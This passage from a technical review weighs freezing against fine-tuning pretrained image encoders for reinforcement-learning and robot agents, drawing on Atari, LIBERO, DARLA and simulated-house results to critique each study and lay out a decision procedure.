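where η is the learning rate for the policy. By the time the encoder has moved appreciably, the policy is no longer random and its gradients carry useful information. Multiplying the reward loss by 0.01 is not a substitute. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a smaller loss produces nearly the same steps unless another loss also reaches the encoder.

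For the same reason, it makes sense to train the policy on the frozen encoder first and unfreeze the encoder afterwards. This adds little work, since the designer will usually want the frozen result anyway.

*Small adapters* restrict what can change instead of how fast. A low-rank adapter keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

In the smallest DINOv2 network, a layer that maps 384 numbers to 384 numbers has 147,456 weights. An adapter made from the product of a 384-by-8 matrix B and an 8-by-384 matrix A has 6,144, about 4% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter does not change the encoder's output at first. Removing the adapter restores the original encoder, so one encoder can serve several tasks, each with its own adapter. An adapter can still learn a shortcut, because 6,144 weights are enough to encode a detail such as the colour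 of a wall.

The designer can also *keep a reward-free loss running* during fine-tuning, which gives the encoder a steady reason to represent the whole scene.

Large robot models need a combination of these remedies. Many of them join a pretrained vision-language model to a new, randomly initialised network that produces continuous movements. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient from this new network slowed training and eroded the knowledge the model had gained in pretraining. They blocked that gradient with a stop-gradient between the two. The pretrained model still learns about the robot by predicting the demonstrated movements as a sequence of symbols, and it also continues to train on ordinary images and text. Robots trained this way learned faster and generalised better than robots trained without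 the stop-gradient. Freezing the pretrained model worked badly, since its original training had not included robot control.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning on Atari

Schwarzer and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for agents that learn from reward. They used 26 Atari games and allowed each agent only 100,000 steps of play, about two hours. Before that, they trained the encoder on 3 million steps of recorded play, with three losses that don't use the game score: predicting later codes, recovering the action, and learning to reach situations picked from the recordings. The recordings came from agents at various stages of learning the game from its score.

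In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Each agent's score is an average over ten training runs per game.

| Encoder | Median over games | Mean over games | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.343 | 0.565 | 3 |
| Pretrained, then trained at the full learning rate | 0.429 | 0.845 | 8 |
| Pretrained and frozen | 0.499 | 0.971 | 8 |
| Pretrained, then trained at 1/100 of the learning rate | 0.679 | 1.149 | 9 |

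Careful fine-tuning produced the best agent, followed by no fine-tuning and then careless fine-tuning. A designer who compared only the second and third rows would wrongly conclude that the encoder should stay frozen. The same mistake probably affects other studies that report only one fine-tuning run, at one learning rate.

The best agent combined fine-tuning with joint training, since it kept one of the three reward-free losses, the prediction of later codes, while it played. Without this loss, the median fell from 0.679 to 0.452 and scores dropped in 19 of the 26 games, though the mean hardly changed. Keeping all three losses was no better than keeping none. The agent without pretraining in the table also used the prediction loss. A purely end-to-end agent, with neither pretraining nor the prediction loss, had a median of 0.161.

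The benefit of this recipe also depended on the size of the network and the source of the recordings. Pretraining helped only slightly with the small three-layer network common in Atari research. The large gains came with bigger networks, which performed poorly without pretraining. When the recordings came from random play, the pretrained agent's median was 0.326, slightly below that of the agent without pretraining, although its mean was higher (0.888) and it did better in 16 games. Every agent played the same game in training and testing, so these results show how quickly agents learn, but not how well they transfer to changed scenes.

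### Mixed results in simulated control

Bagatella and colleagues trained an encoder on reward-free recordings with TD-JEPA, their method of predicting future codes. They then gave the agent an image-based task with rewards and compared fine-tuning the whole agent with freezing the encoder. In one version, the agent learned only from recordings labelled with rewards; in another, it also collected new experience.

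Across four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, pretrained agents learned much faster than an agent trained from scratch, whether their encoder was frozen or fine-tuned. Freezing the encoder was often good enough, but it held some agents back. When Bagatella and colleagues froze only the convolutional layers, which process the image first, and let the encoder's later layers adapt, the gap to full fine-tuning shrank considerably. That suggests the early layers had learned features that suit many tasks, and the later layers could learn whatever was missing. When a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze, the frozen encoder sometimes did better than full fine-tuning.

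For the Control Suite, Bagatella and colleagues picked the task in each environment where the pretrained agent had the most left to learn, which makes these experiments a demanding test in that respect. However, the environments looked the same in training and testing.

In a third study, *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) train the encoder at the same pace as the policy but block all gradients from the actor and critic. The encoder learns to predict the code of the next state from the current state and action. They also tested variants that let the critic's gradient through, with three different weights on the prediction loss. They call these variants "end-to-end", but in this report's terms they are joint training with an auxiliary loss, because the prediction loss remains. The table gives average returns over ten runs after a million steps.

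| Simulated body | Critic's gradient blocked | Critic's gradient let in, best of three weights |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17,123 | 16,472 |
| Hopper | 3,361 | 1,820 |
| Walker2d | 5,718 | 5,013 |
| Ant | 8,605 | 6,626 |
| Humanoid | 7,381 | 5,880 |

Blocking the gradient gave the higher average on all five tasks. The difference is clear for Hopper and Humanoid, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for the other three.

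This seems to contradict Yarats and colleagues, who found the critic's gradient useful. The difference probably comes from the input. Fujimoto and colleagues' agents receive joint angles and velocities instead of images, and the actor and critic get these raw numbers as well as the code. If the code omits something, the policy can still read it from the raw input, so blocking the gradient does no harm. An agent that sees images only through a code cannot recover what the code omits. When Fujimoto and colleagues gave the critic only the codes, without the raw state and action, return fell to 2,268 on Hopper and 6,449 on Humanoid. Their work supports blocking the gradient to the encoder when the policy has another source of information, such as a robot's joint sensors, but it is weak evidence about an agent that receives only images.

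Their agent also addresses the problem of shifting codes. The actor and critic use a snapshot of the encoder, which stays fixed for a set number of steps before a newer one replaces it. Without snapshots, Hopper's return fell from 3,361 to 2,262, while returns for the other four bodies barely changed or fell slightly. A designer working with images can likewise train the encoder continuously in the background and update the policy's copy only occasionally.

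### Robot policies that learn from demonstrations

The largest reported drops in performance from freezing the encoder come from robot policies that imitate recorded demonstrations and use no reward. A demonstration is a much richer training signal than a reward because it gives the correct movement at every moment, in several dimensions. Gradients from demonstrations are therefore more likely to improve the encoder, and less likely to damage it, than gradients from reward.

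*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* tested two versions of a small policy on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one robot arm. Both versions used a DINOv2 encoder with 22 million weights and differed only in whether those weights could change.

| Encoder | Success on LIBERO | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 77.2% | 0.24 |
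| Same network, random initial weights, trained with the policy | 78.1% | 0.59 |

Each success rate comes from 2,000 trials, so its sampling error is about one percentage point. Freezing the encoder lowers the success rate by 20 points, far more than sampling error could explain, while the frozen and randomly initialised encoders perform about equally. But each rate also comes from a single training run, and the variation between runs is unknown.

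The probe predicts the robot's next movements from the visual codes that reach the policy. It scored low with the frozen encoder, and the paper concludes that the frozen policy fails because frozen features retain less detail about the action. The third row casts doubt on this explanation. When the encoder started from random weights, the probe scored far higher than with the frozen encoder (0.59 against 0.24), yet the robot succeeded equally often. In another pair of runs, which used a different type of network, the version with the higher probe score succeeded less often.

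The probe also doesn't examine the encoder directly, because a small trained layer between the encoder and the policy compresses 256 patch codes into 48. The frozen encoder may have recorded the necessary detail, and the compression layer may have failed to extract it. Training a larger network on top of the frozen encoder would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

Pretraining does not always help when the encoder is later fine-tuned. A policy using a ResNet, an older type of image network, succeeded in 74.5% of trials when the ResNet started from weights trained to classify photographs and 82.1% when it started from random weights. Most of the difference came from one group of ten tasks that share a scene and differ only in the instruction.

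These tests would not show whether fine-tuning made the encoder worse at handling unfamiliar scenes, such as a new kitchen. LIBERO's test scenes follow the same distribution as its demonstrations. The paper also reports results on a second benchmark with randomised textures and lighting, but the training data included 25,000 demonstrations with the same kind of variation. The lack of a test on unfamiliar scenes may explain why this paper finds it beneficial to update the encoder with the policy's gradient, while the work on knowledge insulation, where generalisation was a goal, finds it harmful. The pretrained models also differ in size and in the breadth of what they could forget.

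*Sensorimotor Alignment* compared two versions of a robot model built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with about 3 billion weights. Both learned from the same recordings of a real arm, one with a trainable vision encoder and the other with a frozen one. Freezing the encoder lowered the success rate by 40%, which appears to be a relative drop, so a rate of 50% would become 30%. The comparison used each version's best checkpoint, which came after 10,000 steps with the trainable encoder and 30,000 with the frozen one, so extra training did not close the gap.

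The paper explains the drop with its alignment score, which measures how often two scenes with similar codes also call for similar movements. The fine-tuned model scored 0.0245 and the frozen one 0.0144, and the paper concludes that freezing prevents alignment from improving. But its tables show that the same vision-language model scored 0.0188 before any robot training, which suggests that alignment fell when the rest of the model was trained with the vision encoder frozen.

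In this test, the robot learned from real camera images and acted in a simulator built to resemble the real set-up, so the images were somewhat unfamiliar to both the policy and the fine-tuned encoder. Fine-tuning still performed better, which counts against the view that a fine-tuned encoder always breaks down outside its training images. However, the test compared only one pair of models, and the simulator's designers worked to keep the change small.

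### A decision procedure

The evidence supports starting with a frozen encoder and giving it more freedom only when a test shows the need.

1. *Train the policy on the frozen encoder, and once more on the true state from the simulator.* If the scores are close, stop. The encoder isn't what limits the agent.
2. *If the frozen agent is clearly worse, probe the code for the facts the task needs.* If the probe can read them, change what sits on top of the encoder before changing the encoder itself: pass on all the patch codes, add attention pooling or enlarge the policy network.
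3. *If the facts are missing only in places the agent reached late, collect images there and continue the reward-free training on old and new images together.* Then give the policy a new snapshot of the encoder and let it relearn.
4. *If the facts are missing everywhere, fine-tune.* Start from the policy trained in step 1, and set the encoder's learning rate to about a hundredth of the policy's. Keep a reward-free loss running, ideally one that predicts later codes. Use adapters instead if several tasks must share the encoder. With plentiful demonstrations, a higher learning rate is reasonable. Try at least two rates before concluding that fine-tuning doesn't work.
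5. *Run the probe on shifted images before and after fine-tuning.* If its error falls on familiar images and rises on shifted ones, the encoder is specialising in the training scenes.

If step 5 shows a conflict, the choice depends on where the agent will work. In an invented example, the frozen agent succeeds in 70% of familiar scenes and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while the fine-tuned agent succeeds in 90% and 55%. If p is the share of scenes that are familiar, fine-tuning gains 20·p percentage points and loses 5·(1 − p), so it is the better choice when p is above 0.2. This favors the fine-tuned encoder for a robot that stays in one factory and the frozen one for a robot that enters a different home every day.

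## DARLA: a complete case with its transfer results

A robot that enters a different home every day needs an encoder that still works when the scene changes, but most comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned encoders don't test for that. Higgins and colleagues tested for it in 2017 with DARLA, a two-stage agent with a frozen encoder. They compared DARLA with standard agents, a fine-tuned version of DARLA and two other frozen encoders, in a 3D game and on a robot arm. DARLA performed better in nearly every comparison, but its lead over the standard agents ranged from 3% to several hundred per cent.

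### Hats and cans in a pink room

The game takes place in DeepMind Lab. The agent has 60 seconds in a room that holds equal numbers of two kinds of object. It gets +1 for each can or balloon it collects and −1 for each hat or cake. The walls are either green or pink.

| Stage | Green room | Pink room |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder training, no rewards | Every kind of object | Every kind of object |
| Policy training | Hats with cans; cakes with balloons | Cakes with balloons |
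| Test | Not used | Hats with cans |

The agent learns to take cans and avoid hats in the green room, and is then tested on the same task in the pink room. Hats and cans never appeared together in the pink room before the test, but the encoder had trained on images of each there separately. The test scene is therefore out of distribution for the policy but close to the images the encoder trained on.

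This test is milder than the same paper's example of the fruit and the rooms. In DeepMind Lab, every room contains both good and bad objects, so an agent that relied on wall colour alone would gain nothing even in training. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can handle a combination missing from training, but not whether it can resist a strong shortcut.

A simple program that avoided walls collected the first-stage images, because close-ups of walls would otherwise have dominated them. Higgins and colleagues showed every object in both rooms so that the images would contain no accidental link between object and room. According to the blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, DARLA needs a separate first stage because a β-VAE assumes independent images, and an agent that is learning a task doesn't produce them.

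### A loss on features instead of pixels

Higgins and colleagues first trained a β-VAE on pixels. At the values of β that separated the room from the objects, the objects vanished from the reconstructed images. They therefore changed what the loss compares, in three steps.

1. *Train a denoising autoencoder.* It receives images with a random rectangle blanked out and learns to restore the originals. Its encoder reduces the 21,168 numbers in each image to 100, and four further layers expand them again.
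2. *Freeze the denoising autoencoder.* For any image o, let J(o) be the activations in the last of the four expanding layers.
3. *Train the β-VAE.* Its encoder turns o into a code z of 32 numbers, and its decoder turns z into a rebuilt image ô. Both images then pass through the frozen denoising autoencoder, and training maximises

−E‖J(ô) − J(o)‖² − β·KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z))

The first term penalises differences between the features of the two images, and the second is the β-VAE's usual penalty on the information in the latent code. Gradients pass through J to reach the β-VAE's decoder and encoder, but J's weights stay fixed. Once training ends, the policy needs only the β-VAE's encoder.

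Because J comes after the layer of 100 numbers, the method works only if those numbers encode the objects. They evidently did in DeepMind Lab, since the objects reappeared.

With the new loss, β only sets the balance between matching features and limiting the information in the encoding, so β = 1 no longer gives an ordinary VAE. In DeepMind Lab, DARLA used β = 1, and the "entangled" comparison encoder used β = 0.1.

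Higgins and colleagues picked β by eye. They grouped the trained models by how many numbers in the code carried information, counting those with an average spread σ below 0.75, and then checked each group by varying one number at a time. The chosen encoder used 20 of its 32 numbers in DeepMind Lab, while the entangled one used all 32.

### One frozen encoder under three learning algorithms

In the second stage, the frozen encoder replaced the image-processing layers of three quite different algorithms.

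*DQN*, the deep Q-network, takes the last four frames as input. The encoder processes each frame separately and outputs 64 numbers for it, presumably the 32 means and the 32 spreads. The resulting 256 numbers then pass through two layers of 512 units.

*A3C* trains an actor and a critic on experience from copies of the game running in parallel (16 here). Its network has a memory and also receives the previous action and reward.

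*Episodic control* chooses actions from a table instead of training a network on reward. The table records the highest return that has followed each pair of code and action. In a new situation, the agent finds the ten most similar codes, averages their returns for each action and takes the action with the highest average.

Episodic control depends directly on distances between codes. If a can in the pink room has a code closer to a cake in the pink room than to a can in the green room, the agent looks up the wrong returns. A disentangled code doesn't rule this out, because a large difference in the number for the room can outweigh the difference between objects. Unlike a neural network, the table of stored returns can't learn to ignore the room.

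### Reaching with a simulated arm and a real one

The second task was to move the hand of a Jaco robot arm as close as possible to an object, guided only by a camera. Each episode lasted 150 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, so no agent could score above 150. Even a perfect agent would have scored less, because the arm started high above the table.

Higgins and colleagues collected 4 million simulated images of 64 by 64 pixels for the encoder. The arm reached for invisible "phantom" objects at random positions while the visible object lay somewhere else, because always reaching for the visible object would have linked the positions of hand and object throughout the data.

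The objects took up enough of these images that an ordinary β-VAE with a pixel loss worked, so DARLA's encoder did not use the denoising autoencoder. β was 175 for DARLA and 1 for the entangled encoder. DARLA's encoder used only eight of its 32 latent variables.

The policy learned with A3C in simulation. The colour of the object and table and the position of the camera varied from episode to episode. The simulator also added noise to the movements and imitated the delays of the real arm. There were two tests:

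- In simulation, the object had colours held out from training, and the camera moved to positions and angles that barely overlapped with the earlier ones.
- On the real arm, colours and camera positions varied as they had in training, but the images came from a real camera, with shadows and reflections that the simulator didn't model.

Both tests were out of distribution for the encoder as well as the policy.

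### The transfer scores

The table gives the average reward per episode in the changed scenes, without any further training.

| Test | Standard agent | UNREAL | DARLA, fine-tuned | Frozen entangled β-VAE | Frozen denoising autoencoder | DARLA, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, DQN | 1.86 ± 3.91 | – | 13.36 ± 5.80 | 3.45 ± 4.47 | 7.83 ± 4.47 | 10.25 ± 5.46 |
| Lab, A3C | 5.32 ± 3.36 | 4.13 ± 3.95 | 1.40 ± 2.16 | 15.66 ± 5.19 | 6.74 ± 2.81 | 19.70 ± 5.43 |
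| Lab, episodic control | −0.41 ± 4.21 | – | – | 5.69 ± 3.73 | 5.59 ± 3.37 | 11.41 ± 3.52 |
| Simulated arm | 97.64 ± 9.02 | – | 86.59 ± 5.53 | 84.77 ± 4.42 | 85.15 ± 7.43 | 100.85 ± 2.92 |
| Real arm | 94.56 ± 3.55 | – | 99.25 ± 2.30 | 59.99 ± 15.05 | 100.72 ± 4.70 | 108.20 ± 5.97 |

The standard agents for DQN, A3C and the arm are trained end-to-end, but the standard episodic control agent isn't, because that algorithm has no encoder for the reward to train.

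Frozen DARLA has the best score in four of the five transfer tests. Higgins and colleagues report that its scores differ from every other agent's at p < 0.01, based on 60 to 150 values per agent. But the paper's training curves average 20 random seeds. If the transfer scores also came from 20 trained copies of each agent, each tested several times, the values weren't independent and the significance tests overstate the certainty.

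If the ± figures are standard deviations and each agent has 20 independent values, DARLA's lead over the end-to-end agent is only 1.5 standard errors on the simulated arm, which could well be chance, but almost nine on the real arm. Its lead over the entangled encoder with A3C would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but no longer below p = 0.01.

### The 270% figure

The paper's headline result is a median improvement of 270.3%. That is exactly the gain over the standard agent with A3C in DeepMind Lab:

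(19.70 − 5.32) / 5.32 = 2.703

The same calculation gives 451% for DQN, 3.3% for the simulated arm and 14.4% for the real one. It gives no meaningful percentage for episodic control, because the standard agent's score is negative. Ignoring the minus sign gives a gain of about 2,900%, and the median of the five figures is then indeed 270.3%. Without episodic control, the median would be 142%.

These results differ too much for any of the medians to summarize them well. Percentages also mean little when the baseline is close to zero, as it is for DQN, so the differences in points are easier to interpret. In DeepMind Lab, DARLA had a large advantage, collecting between 8 and 14 more good objects per episode than the standard agent, after subtracting the bad ones. On the simulated arm, it gained 3 points out of a possible 150.

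### Where the advantage came from

DARLA's encoder had trained on images of hats and cans in the pink room, which the end-to-end agents had never received before the test. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of the two-stage design with the effect of extra data. The comparison with UNREAL has the same problem. Higgins and colleagues take UNREAL's low score as evidence that reward-free training isn't enough by itself, but its auxiliary tasks used only the images it collected while learning the task, and none of those showed a hat or a can against pink walls.

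The other frozen encoders are a much better control because they trained on the same images as DARLA's. Comparing DARLA with the entangled β-VAE divides DARLA's gain into two parts.

| Test | From standard agent to frozen entangled β-VAE | From entangled β-VAE to DARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, DQN | +1.6 | +6.8 |
| Lab, A3C | +10.3 | +4.0 |
| Lab, episodic control | +6.1 | +5.7 |
| Simulated arm | −12.9 | +16.1 |
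| Real arm | −34.6 | +48.2 |

The first column of differences shows the combined effect of everything that comes with a frozen, pretrained encoder, including the extra images. With A3C, this effect accounts for 72% of the gain in DeepMind Lab. On the arm the effect is negative, so a frozen encoder with the wrong β was considerably worse than end-to-end learning.

On the arm task, the end-to-end agent also had its smallest disadvantage in data, because it trained on randomly varied colours and camera positions. DARLA's lead in simulation was correspondingly small. This is consistent with the extra images having mattered a great deal in DeepMind Lab, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

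The second column is positive in every row, which is the strongest evidence in the paper, since only β differs between the two encoders. But a higher β both separates the factors of the scene and reduces the total information in the code. A policy that receives eight informative numbers has fewer irrelevant details to overfit to than one that receives 32, whether or not those eight are disentangled. Applying a fixed random rotation to DARLA's code before giving it to the policy could distinguish the two effects, because it would keep all the information but mix the factors together. The paper does not include this experiment.

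DARLA also learned the original task faster than the other two frozen encoders and reached a higher score on it, so some of its lead in the changed scenes must come from a better policy overall, not only from greater robustness. The paper shows scores on the original task only as curves, so it's hard to say how much of the lead this explains.

With DQN and A3C in DeepMind Lab, DARLA agents with frozen encoders improved faster at first but ended up roughly 20% below agents whose encoders could learn from reward. Higgins and colleagues consider this worthwhile for better transfer, but an agent that will only work in familiar rooms would lose performance without benefiting from the transfer.

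### Fine-tuning helped DQN and ruined A3C

The fine-tuned version of DARLA started with the same encoder but updated it with the reward gradient. It learned the source task quickly and matched the end-to-end agents' final scores there. With A3C, however, it scored only 1.40 on transfer, compared with 19.70 for the frozen version and 5.32 for an agent that started from random weights. This would be expected if training on reward specialized the encoder to the training scenes.

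With DQN, the fine-tuned agent scored 13.36 in the changed scene and the frozen one scored 10.25. That difference might be due to chance if there were only 20 independent runs, but the fine-tuned agent showed no sign of the collapse. Fine-tuning gave DQN a high score in the source domain without lowering its transfer score.

Higgins and colleagues call the result curious but don't explain it. They point out that A3C learns from its current behaviour, while DQN also learns from stored experience. A plausible explanation is that DQN's memory mixes old and new images, so its encoder has to keep working for a wide range of scenes. A3C uses each batch of experience once, and its later batches come from an increasingly narrow policy. This can only be part of the answer, because DQN's memory contained no hats or cans in pink rooms either.

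With A3C on the robot arm, fine-tuning lowered the score by 14 points in simulation and 9 on the real robot. These drops were much smaller than in DeepMind Lab, and the fine-tuned agent still beat the end-to-end one on the real arm. The paper doesn't mention reducing the learning rate for the encoder, so gentler fine-tuning, like the kind that worked best on Atari, might have done better.

DARLA is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can destroy transfer. It doesn't show that fine-tuning usually does.

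### The correlation with disentangling

Higgins and colleagues tested whether disentangling was the cause by training encoders with different values of β and giving each to an agent that used episodic control. The encoders' disentangling scores correlated at 0.6 with the agents' transfer scores, so one accounts for about 36% of the variance in the other.

The way they calculated the disentangling score matters a good deal here:

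1. Take images of rooms that contain a single object, and encode them.
2. Train linear classifiers to read the room and the object from the codes, using only some of the eight combinations of room and object.
3. Measure the classifiers' accuracy on the remaining combinations.

This score comes from a probe tested on shifted images. The shift is the same kind as in the game, since both the classifier and the policy meet familiar objects in rooms where they haven't seen them before. It would therefore be surprising if the score didn't correlate with transfer performance in the game. An encoder can score badly because its code is entangled or because it doesn't encode the objects at all.

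On this reading, the correlation agrees with the robot-finger experiments. In those, shifted probes predicted transfer, but disentangling didn't once Träuble and colleagues controlled for how much information the codes contained. The two studies appear to conflict mainly because Higgins and colleagues call their probe score a measure of disentangling. They did check that the score agreed with their visual impression of how disentangled the models were. Of three example models, the one that looked most disentangled scored 0.457, the middling one 0.196 and the entangled one 0.065.

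Later work also gives reason to doubt that disentangling is enough for generalising to new combinations. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers on the codes of several disentangling models and tested them on new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes. Accuracy was often no better than guessing, and linear classifiers did worst. The same models did well on randomly selected test images, so the new combinations caused the poor results. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentangling and this kind of generalisation as unclear, and notes that highly disentangled models can fail when the factors interact.

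### What DARLA shows about denoising autoencoders

The denoising autoencoder has two separate jobs in the paper, and the evidence for each is different.

As the agent's only encoder, it clearly outperformed the standard agents with DQN and episodic control. With A3C it scored about the same as the standard agent (6.74 against 5.32), and it did worse on the simulated arm and somewhat better on the real one. It never outperformed frozen DARLA.

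The denoising autoencoder's best result was on the real arm, where it scored 100.72, compared with 59.99 for the entangled β-VAE. The study doesn't establish that blanking out rectangles in the training images contributed to this result, because it doesn't include the same autoencoder trained on undamaged images. The two encoders also differ in whether their codes contain random noise. Learning to repair damaged images could have prepared the autoencoder for the shadows and reflections of a real camera, but testing that would require the missing comparison.

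Computing the β-VAE's loss on features from a denoising autoencoder restored objects that had been missing from the reconstructed images. The evidence for this benefit consists of those images. Higgins and colleagues say that the denoising autoencoder's features worked best in practice, but they give no figures for alternatives. The table also has no DeepMind Lab agent with a β-VAE trained on pixels, so the transfer scores there reflect the denoising autoencoder and β-VAE combined. On the robot arm, DARLA had the best scores without the denoising autoencoder, so the design as a whole doesn't depend on it.

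### Reruns in other environments

Several other groups have rebuilt DARLA or something close to it, usually as a baseline for their own method. None of the reruns below used the original game or the Jaco arm, so they test whether the approach works elsewhere but can't confirm the original numbers. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

The most detailed rerun is by Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*. They trained policies in the original CarRacing game and tested them in six altered versions. The encoder's training images came from the original and four of the altered versions. Their own method, LUSR, splits the encoder's output into a part that all versions share and a part specific to each version, and gives the policy only the shared part. The scores are averages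 over three trained models.

| Encoder | Original game | New colours, two versions | New colours and patterns, two versions | Background colour new to the encoder | All changes at once, new to the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLA, β = 10 | 846 | 646 and 251 | −73 and −63 | 631 | −66 |
| DARLA, β = 30 | 851 | 835 and 819 | −61 and −73 | 807 | −73 |
| DARLA, β = 100 | 779 | 704 and 208 | 452 and 28 | 540 | 182 |
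| Ordinary VAE | 817 | 617 and 283 | 485 and 224 | 595 | 333 |
| LUSR | 805 | 804 and 807 | 803 and 782 | 801 | 679 |

At β = 30, DARLA's main claim holds up well for colours. The agent's score barely dropped, even with a background colour that was new to both the encoder and the policy, and it did far better than an agent with an ordinary VAE. But when the experimenters added patterns, such as a red blob at a fixed place in the image, DARLA failed completely, while the agent with the ordinary VAE kept part of its score.

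Choosing β is a serious practical difficulty. DARLA scored nearly the same in the original game at β = 10 and β = 30 (846 and 851), but in one recoloured version it scored 251 at β = 10 and 819 at β = 30. A designer without access to the changed scenes could not have told from the training scores that β = 30 was so much better. In another rerun, *Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer* (2023) tried six values from 0.1 to 10 and got the best results at 2.

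Xing and colleagues also tested the agents after every million steps of training. The transfer scores of DARLA and the ordinary VAE gradually fell, while LUSR's stayed level. This suggests that their policies came to depend on the parts of the code that record colour and pattern, which can happen even when the code is disentangled. A designer might therefore get better transfer by stopping training early.

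DARLA did worse in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Xing and colleagues trained the policy on evening scenes, where DARLA scored 842 and the ordinary VAE scored 1,114. DARLA's score dropped to 194 at noon and 188 in heavy rain, while the ordinary VAE's dropped to 674 and 846. They suspect that β removed too much information from these more complicated images, which would also explain DARLA's low score in training.

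*Prompt-based Visual Alignment for Zero-shot Policy Transfer* (2024) used the same simulator with different weather. DARLA's encoder trained on images of clear and rainy noons, and its policy trained only in clear weather. It scored 1,207 in clear weather, the lowest of eight methods, and 1,257 in the rain, so its score did not drop in weather that was new only to the policy. In three kinds of weather that were also new to the encoder, it scored 450, 163 and 1,060. Both driving studies compare DARLA with other transfer methods, but neither includes a plain end-to-end agent.

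Caudéran, Boeshertz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning*, compare a two-stage agent with an end-to-end one. Their encoder is a VAE with the penalty β·|KL − C|, where the target C rises during training so that the code can gradually hold more information. The policy learned by imitating an expert instead of from reward, so this is a variation on DARLA more than a replication. In a game where a cart balances a pole, with a maximum score of 500, the end-to-end agent fell from 452 to 55 when familiar colours appeared in a new combination, while the two-stage agent scored 500. With a background colour absent from training, the two-stage agent scored 326 and the end-to-end agent scored 60.

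In Super Mario, the two-stage agent scored 306 on a level it hadn't trained on, slightly less than random actions (353). The end-to-end agent scored 556. Caudéran and colleagues point out that the new level changes the positions of the obstacles as well as the colours. The policy therefore has to choose actions in situations it wasn't trained on, and a better encoder can't supply that ability.

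## Two-stage against end-to-end agents in unfamiliar scenes

Most reruns of DARLA left out a plain end-to-end agent, so they provide little evidence on whether a separate first stage improves transfer. Several larger studies have compared the two designs more directly, and their results conflict. In a 2024 study, agents that learned their own encoders performed better in changed scenes than agents with frozen ones. In studies from 2025 and 2026, some agents with frozen encoders kept working in scenes where most others failed. Differences in how the studies set up their tests probably explain much of the conflict.

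### What a fair comparison needs

DARLA's encoder was trained on images that the end-to-end agents it was compared with never received. This gap is much larger with ready-made encoders such as DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million photographs. If an agent with DINOv2 wins, the reason may be the extra photographs rather than the order of training. A study can control for this by training the first-stage encoder only on the kind of images the end-to-end agent collects, or by giving the end-to-end agent the extra images through an auxiliary loss. The problem doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working robot, since DINOv2 is free to download.

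The measured benefit of a pretrained representation also depends on how strong the end-to-end baseline is. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained policies for a simulated robot hand by imitation. A policy using a frozen R3M encoder succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 19.4% for a small network trained from scratch. Randomly shifting each training image by a few pixels raised the small network's success rate to 63.1%, about the same as R3M's.

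Changing one visual factor at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple platform game with 34 pairs of training and test settings that isolate individual visual changes. The game stays the same, so any loss in performance has to come from the agent's response to the new images. After some changes, the agent still moved forward but no longer completed the task. Return alone can hide this failure, so a study should also report how often agents finish.

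A comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds, and several scenes. In the house study described next, new surface materials lowered success by 9 points on average in one house and by 58 in another. A study should report the score in the changed scene as well as the drop from the training scene, because an agent that scores poorly in the training scene can't drop far.

### Five houses with new surfaces and objects

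Srivastava, Sathish and Rao ran the most detailed of these comparisons in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*. Their agents must find an object, such as a bed or a fridge, in a simulated house. At each step, an agent can move forward 25 cm, turn, or tilt its camera. It succeeds if the object is in view and within 1.5 metres before 200 steps run out.

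Each agent trained for 300,000 steps in one house with one fixed goal. Five houses and five seeds gave 25 runs for each of eight types of agent. Srivastava and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, in altered copies of the same house. They changed the materials of the walls, floors and ceilings, the lighting, the sky, the goal object, the other objects and the clutter, separately and together. They confirmed in the simulator that the agent could still reach the same parts of the floor and start from the same places.

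Five of the agents learn with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm. One is purely end-to-end, and another is the same agent trained with random changes to image brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The other three use frozen encoders: DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (MAE), and I-JEPA, which learned to predict the representations of hidden parts of a photograph.

The remaining three agents learn a world model. DreamerV3 learns to rebuild images from its code, unlike TD-MPC2, which chooses actions by trying out many short action sequences in its model. Both train their encoders to predict rewards and future codes, so they are closer to joint training than to pure end-to-end learning. The last agent is TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 codes as its input.

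The table gives the share of successful episodes. Each column adds changes to the one before.

| Agent | Training house | New surfaces, lighting and sky | Plus new objects | Plus clutter (full change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, end-to-end | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| PPO with augmentation | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| PPO on frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| PPO on frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
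| PPO on frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 on frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

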